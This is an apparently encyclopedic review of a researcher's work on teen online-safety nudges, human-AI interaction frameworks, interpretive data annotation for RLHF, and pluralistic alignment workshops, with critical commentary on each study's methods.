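Wan was the third of eight authors on *Tricky vs. Transparent* (Agha, Park and colleagues, 2024), a study about testing "nudges", on-screen prompts that warn teenagers about a risk and leave the decision to them. The researchers wanted to build a simulated social network where teenagers would meet realistic risks without real danger. They held online focus groups with 20 Americans aged 13 to 18 and asked them to criticize the plans.

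The teenagers found many of the planned risks too obvious. Eleven said that a fake account sending scam links should be more deceptive, for instance by having a photo and chatting first. All 20 liked a filter that hid bullying comments, but 14 also wanted the option to see what it had hidden. Twelve accepted that researchers would have to pose as other users, since participants who knew everything would not react naturally.

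One exchange relates closely to Wan's interest in dissenting annotators. The researchers had invented a socially awkward boy who asks for too much personal information, and many participants thought he should seem naive and awkward. An autistic participant objected to presenting awkward people as unsafe, so the researchers decided to make the character outgoing instead. They gave more weight to the reason for the objection than to the number of people who raised it, which a majority vote cannot do.

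The focus groups show what these teenagers found believable and acceptable, but not whether nudges protect anyone. The first author, Agha, took up that question in her dissertation, *Co-Designing and Evaluating Adolescent Online Safety Nudges with Teens* (2024). She built the simulated network and reported that teenagers found nudges most effective in high-risk situations, such as exposure to explicit content.

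The earliest of these studies, the 2020 CaringBridge poster *How much is a "like" worth?* by Wan, Levonian and Yarosh, looked at behavior without asking anyone about it. It used survival analysis, a set of methods for modeling the time until an event. For some users, likes were more strongly associated with staying than written comments were, which surprised the researchers. Early responses from visitors mattered less for the more active users.

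The poster describes these associations as the impact of likes, but the study only observed users and did not assign likes at random. Someone with a large and attentive family may get more likes and also have more reason to keep posting. People also stop posting on a health site for reasons unrelated to its design, such as recovery or death.

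## Position papers and workshops on whose values AI should reflect

Two of Wan's papers classify existing systems by what people do in them, and a third argues that annotators should interpret texts as well as label them. None of the three reports experiments or interviews. Wan has also helped organize workshops on pluralistic alignment.

### Users, laborers and co-writers

In *User or Labor*, Wan, Etori and colleagues (2022) distinguish users, whom the machine serves, from laborers, who work for it. They collected 73 papers from NLP and HCI and kept the 33 in which people and machines interacted directly. For each system, they asked who starts the interaction, who ends it and who benefits, and arrived at four types.

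| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human teacher, machine learner | People demonstrate a task, the machine copies it, and people check the result | ActiveAnno: annotators label documents by hand until the program has enough examples to label the rest |
| Machine-leading | The machine starts, and people's corrections improve the model | Interactive Entity Linking: the program selects names in a text for people to annotate, until its accuracy is high |
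| Human-leading | A person starts, the machine makes suggestions, and the person chooses | Wordcraft: a writer prompts a story editor, picks from its options and decides when to stop |
| Collaborators | Either side starts and the other responds | A word-guessing game: a person and a program give hints and guess over ten rounds |

Wan and colleagues write that in the machine-leading type, people improve the model and gain nothing themselves. But paid annotators earn a wage, and the company that owns the model profits when it gets better. The framework leaves out wages and owners, which is a gap in a paper about labor.

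The types also overlap. The paper describes collaboration as having no explicit benefit for either side, but one of its examples is a rumor-checking service that improved its classifier and made journalists more productive. The paper's text and summary table also classify two of the systems differently.

The framework is more useful for spotting bad designs. In Wan and colleagues' example, a writer deliberately uses "ain't" in colloquial English, and a program trained on standard English tries to correct it. The program overrides the writer's choice when the writer should be leading.

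In *CoCo Matrix*, Wan, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked how to recognize a writer's own contribution when the writer uses a writing assistant. They tried to describe the writing process, while other researchers mostly judged the finished text or asked writers to rate the tool. They used a 1981 theory by Linda Flower and John Hayes that divides writing into planning, translating ideas into text, and reviewing.

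Its two dimensions come from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is:

H(X) = −Σ P(xᵢ) log P(xᵢ)

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability of each possible outcome. Information gain is the drop in uncertainty about T after learning a:

IG(T, a) = H(T) − H(T|a)

If a story could end in four equally likely ways, the reader's uncertainty is 2 bits. A paragraph that rules out two of the endings leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so its information gain is 1 bit. In the matrix, entropy stands for how varied the style and content can be, and information gain stands for how much new content reaches the reader.

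Wan and colleagues placed 16 systems in the quadrant where entropy and gain are both high. In these, the writer plans and the program drafts. TaleBrush, for example, writes a story from a prompt, a character's name and a line showing the character's fortunes. Seven systems combine high entropy with low gain, such as Metaphoria, which offers a range of metaphors for a keyword. Nine tools that check things like readability are low on both. Only two systems combine low entropy with high gain. One is Sparks, which suggests sentences to inspire science writers. Wan and colleagues consider this quadrant the most promising for new tools because the writer still chooses the wording.

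But they placed the systems by judgment and did not calculate either quantity for any system. Under the formulas, the information gained about a variable cannot exceed its entropy, so low entropy with high gain is possible only if the two dimensions measure different things. The paper does not define the probabilities precisely enough to tell whether they do. That quadrant may be nearly empty partly because of how the matrix defines it. The 34 placements come from only 30 papers, since a few appear in more than one quadrant.

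### What annotators could add to a label

Wan's fullest statement on annotation is *From Noise to Nuance* (2025), which grew out of her 2024 workshop paper with Jie Gao, *Leveraging the Strengths of Qualitative Analysis to Improve Data Annotation*. Wan and Gao suggested that annotation could borrow qualitative analysis's way of managing disagreement, its repeated revision of labels, and its layers of codes and themes. They expected discussion to lead to common ground and unambiguous codes. The 2025 paper leaves more room for unresolved disagreement and gives much more attention to the annotators.

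For the longer paper, Wan and colleagues searched NLP and HCI venues for work on subjective annotation published between January 2018 and April 2024. They screened 3,768 records and kept 101 papers, all about text. For qualitative analysis, they relied on textbooks and methodological writing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets actual annotation practice against recommended qualitative practice, and qualitative researchers also run short of time and cut corners.

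Still, the differences they describe are plausible. Qualitative researchers code their own material, choose how long a passage to code, and stop when new passages no longer produce new codes. Crowd workers get short texts and fixed labels from someone else, usually without the wider context, and the project ends when the dataset is large enough. They have little reason to think hard about a text and nowhere to record their thoughts.

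Wan and colleagues distinguish two levels of analysis. At the descriptive level, a person identifies what is in the text and stays close to its wording. At the interpretive level, the person asks what the concern is, how strong it is, and what reasons or intentions lie behind it, and answers from their own position. Most annotation projects stay at the first level, even when they use detailed scales or several layers of labels. The paper makes five recommendations for reaching the second:

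1. Reward annotators for interpretations, and not only for basic labels.
2. Let annotators extend the labels, for example with free text, and let the set of labels change during the project.
3. Run a pilot within the research team, whose members act as annotators and come up with as many readings as they can.
4. Invite annotators to share their experiences, values and beliefs in addition to demographics.
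5. Ask annotators for the evidence or reasoning behind each label.

Agreement on an Arabic irony dataset from the review rose after the researchers revised the labels. Annotators first sorted 100 tweets into "ironic" and "not ironic", with a kappa of 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers refined the definition and added the label "ambiguous". Two experts then labeled the full dataset independently, with a kappa of 0.92.

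The second recommendation is harder to follow with crowd workers. When qualitative researchers add a code, they can go back and recode the earlier passages. Crowd workers may have left by then, so researchers who rely on them have to pay for relabeling or accept that early and late items were labeled with different sets of options.

The third could also backfire. If a team writes its instructions to draw out the readings it thought of in the pilot, annotators may report those readings and leave out others.

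### Three judgments of one answer

Wan and colleagues illustrate the recommendations with an RLHF dataset from the AI company Anthropic. To build it, crowd workers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model and then chose the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Agreement between researchers and crowd workers averaged about 63 percent.

In the example, a user asks what card skimming is. Answer A describes a person who steals card details with a device, either by recording the magnetic stripe with a camera or by secretly reading the card's digital information. Answer B only says that skimming is the use of an electronic device to capture card information. Wan and colleagues imagine three annotators:

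- A social worker who values social responsibility chooses A as more harmful because it gives too much detail about irresponsible behavior.
- A lawyer who values safety also chooses A because the illegal information is too explicit.
- A journalist who values clarity chooses B because it has little detail and no tone of warning.

The social worker then adds a comment that the two options did not allow for, saying that A is too specific, but that B is also highly harmful, and more open to misuse, because it has no warning.

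A majority vote would record only that A is worse. Keeping all three votes also records how strong the preference is. In the Bradley-Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores, the probability that people judge A more harmful is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the harm scores of the two answers. A two-thirds probability puts the scores ln 2, or about 0.69, apart. Any other 2-to-1 vote would give the same gap, whatever the voters' reasons.

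The three annotators' reasons suggest that a short definition with a clear warning would be better than either A or B, because it would meet all of their objections. No number of votes between A and B would reveal that. This is the paper's best argument for collecting explanations.

The scenario is invented, however, and the paper does not test whether its recommendations improve a model. Each annotator also has only one value, which follows from a profession. This is close to the stereotyping that Wan had warned about in her work on demographics. None of the annotators notices that a camera cannot read the data on a magnetic stripe. A fraud investigator would probably have noticed, and the resulting disagreement would have been about a fact rather than about values.

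### Which judgments to leave to machines

Explanations take time, and human feedback is already expensive. Wan and colleagues report that annotators for the Anthropic dataset cost more than $60,000. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons, is cheaper. Wan and colleagues argue that developers can reduce human work at the descriptive level and spend the money on interpretation, where people are harder to replace. They add that a small dataset may be enough if it is rich and representative. They present the recommendations as a toolbox and say that people satisfied with surface-level labels may not need them.

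The reply assumes that a model can take over the basic choice between A and B, but whether it can depends on whose choice the developer wants to know. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and beat chance for 79.2 percent of users. The researchers judged this accuracy useful for early diagnostics but too low to replace human evaluation. GPT-4o-mini is small and several generations old, so a current model might do better. Still, choosing between two options is a descriptive task, and the model was poor at predicting individual people's choices.

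AI labels are easier to defend when they represent an average over many people, provided that developers check them against human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines human labels with AI labels and defines bias as any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and people's. In the card-skimming case, an AI judge that chose A two-thirds of the time would count as unbiased, even if its choices had nothing to do with detail or warnings. This check covers only the descriptive level, so it fits the division of work that Wan and colleagues propose.

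Developers can also get more from a fixed budget by choosing which pairs of answers people compare. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested several methods for selecting pairs. One based on Swiss tournaments, which picks the comparisons likely to yield the most information, significantly outperformed the others when annotations were scarce. This weakens the general objection that human feedback costs too much, but the resulting ranking of answers doesn't show why people ranked them differently.

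It is harder to say whether models can also supply the interpretations. A current model can easily write what a journalist might object to in answer B, but Wan and colleagues do not test whether such reasons match those of real journalists. Shetty and colleagues found that prompted models failed to reproduce the structure of human disagreement, which is a reason to doubt that they would match.

One risk of mixing the two kinds of work is that annotators who see a model's label before they interpret a text may simply justify it, much as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. A project that follows Wan's advice should probably collect people's judgments first.

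### Asking annotators about their lives

Later researchers have tried parts of what Wan and colleagues recommend, though apparently without building on their paper. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested whether annotators label differently after talking about their own experience. Each of the 104 participants read ten of 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender and rated how harmful they were on a five-point scale.

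Sixty of the annotators first read about a contested situation, such as a town hall meeting on housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them about their connection to the subject, in up to five turns, and wrote a short first-person account from their answers, which they could consult while labeling. The other 44 started labeling the posts without these steps. Both groups had to give reasons for every label, so the experiment tests Wan's fourth recommendation but not her fifth.

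The interview made the labels more varied. The average entropy of the ratings for a post rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits, where 2.32 would mean that all five ratings were equally common. Average harm ratings rose from 2.78 to 3.12. In a sample of 240 explanations, the share that drew on the annotator's own experience, group membership or knowledge of how such language is used rose from 21 to 51 percent. Annotators were about as likely as before to commit to one reading, but they reached it from different starting points.

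Recruiting people with relevant experience, by contrast, made no significant difference to the harm ratings. This result supports Wan's view that developers should ask for more than demographics. People not recruited for such experience often drew on some of their own anyway, for example by judging a post about gender through their class or the region where they grew up.

The evidence is preliminary. Munir and colleagues wrote the posts to be as divisive as possible, and the main effects on individuals were modest, with p-values of 0.029 and 0.041 before any correction for multiple tests. Annotators who have just spent several minutes on their experience may also mention it because they think the researchers want them to. Greater variety is an improvement only if people really hold the new readings, which the experiment cannot establish. Munir and colleagues also did not train a model on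 the labels, so nobody yet knows whether such labels produce a better model.

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked for the same kind of information during labeling. Thirty crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts, marked which parts of their identity had mattered to their judgment, and explained how. Some questioned their own standing to judge, and some changed their minds. The task took 32 minutes on average at £9 an hour, or £4.80 per person for two rounds of labeling. At that price, few developers would do this for every comparison in a large dataset. The interview in Munir and colleagues' study would not have to be repeated for each comparison, because a platform could reuse the personal account in later tasks. The median session lasted 51 minutes with the interview and 44 without.

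Qualitative methods can also be used for the opposite goal, reducing disagreement. In *From Variance to Invariance*, Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026) used them to label the causes of inflation given in news articles. Junbo Huang, the first author, is at the University of Hamburg and is not Wan's adviser. To reduce errors and build a shared understanding of the task, economics students discussed unclear cases after each pilot round, and the team added categories such as wages and housing costs.

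This shows that labels can evolve when annotators are few, trained and in regular contact, but there was no comparison group to show that the discussions helped. Measured agreement also depended heavily on what counted as a match. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement about the full causal story was 0.68 if any overlap counted and 0.13 if only identical stories did. Researchers who want to preserve disagreement therefore have to decide first which differences count as disagreement.

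Asking about people's lives also creates privacy risks. Wan and colleagues call for informed consent, fair pay, anonymized data where possible, and incentives that do not pressure people to disclose. The last condition conflicts with their first recommendation, because paying people for personal interpretation puts the most pressure on those who most need the money.

Removing names may not be enough to keep annotators anonymous. A few demographic attributes can single out one annotator, and a story about a particular migration or job reveals far more. Several of Munir and colleagues' participants described discrimination or insecure immigration status. The researchers delete worker IDs and review the accounts before release, but they also warn that the emotional effort of giving these accounts burdens workers.

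### The pluralistic alignment workshops

Richer annotations are of little use unless developers know what to do with conflicting answers. The Pluralistic Alignment workshops address this problem. NeurIPS lists nine organizers for the first, held in December 2024: Wan, Kang, Maarten Sap, Amy Zhang, Mitchell Gordon, Mikhail Terekhov, Moksh Jain, Caglar Gulcehre and He He. The program had more than 40 contributions, none of them by Wan. In 2023, she also helped organize Community-driven AI, a workshop on involving communities in data-driven decisions.

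Wan, Kang, Sap and Zhang returned as organizers of the ICML workshop in Seoul on July 11, 2026, joined by JinYeong Bak, Yohan Jo, Liwei Jiang, Taylor Sorensen and Kshitish Ghate. *Pluralistic AI* (2026), the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's announcement, describes the aim as bringing diverse perspectives, values and expertise into AI alignment, partly by learning from established forms of governance and consensus-building. Because it is a joint text, it does not show Wan's own views on AI governance.

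The organizers invited papers from machine learning, HCI, philosophy, social science and policy. Several topics, including privacy in pluralistic systems and methods for handling annotation disagreements, are close to Wan's research. Others go well beyond it, such as laws for deploying pluralistic AI and democratic processes for deciding which values it should have. The announced program had a panel, a poster session and four speakers: Alice Oh, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Xiaoyuan Yi and Gordon, who had worked on jury learning.

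Researchers in this field often use three definitions that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Take the question of whether it is wrong to eat meat:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, for instance by setting out the main positions in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
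- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of a Buddhist or a livestock farmer.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers match those of a population. If 30 percent of a country's people think eating meat is wrong, the model says so in 30 percent of its replies.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as steerable pluralism because personalization steers a model toward one user's values. Current chatbots may already be partly Overton-pluralistic, since their longer replies tend to mention several views. Developers are also trying to train models directly for Overton pluralism. An earlier system combined a main model with smaller ones for particular communities, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training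 a single small model to produce the range of views.

Each kind of pluralism needs different information from annotators. For distributional pluralism, a developer needs all the votes from a representative group. Steerable pluralism also requires some knowledge of who cast them. Overton pluralism depends most on reasons, since a reply that sets out several positions has to explain why people hold them. The extra information that Wan and colleagues want to collect would therefore help most with steerable and Overton pluralism.

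None of the definitions settles whose values should count. A model that matches a population will repeat its prejudices as often as people hold them, and a steerable model can adopt a hateful perspective on request. Overton pluralism excludes unreasonable answers, but someone has to decide which answers are unreasonable. The ICML organizers' topics included the related problem of what to do when a pluralistic system represents values that some cultural groups find offensive.
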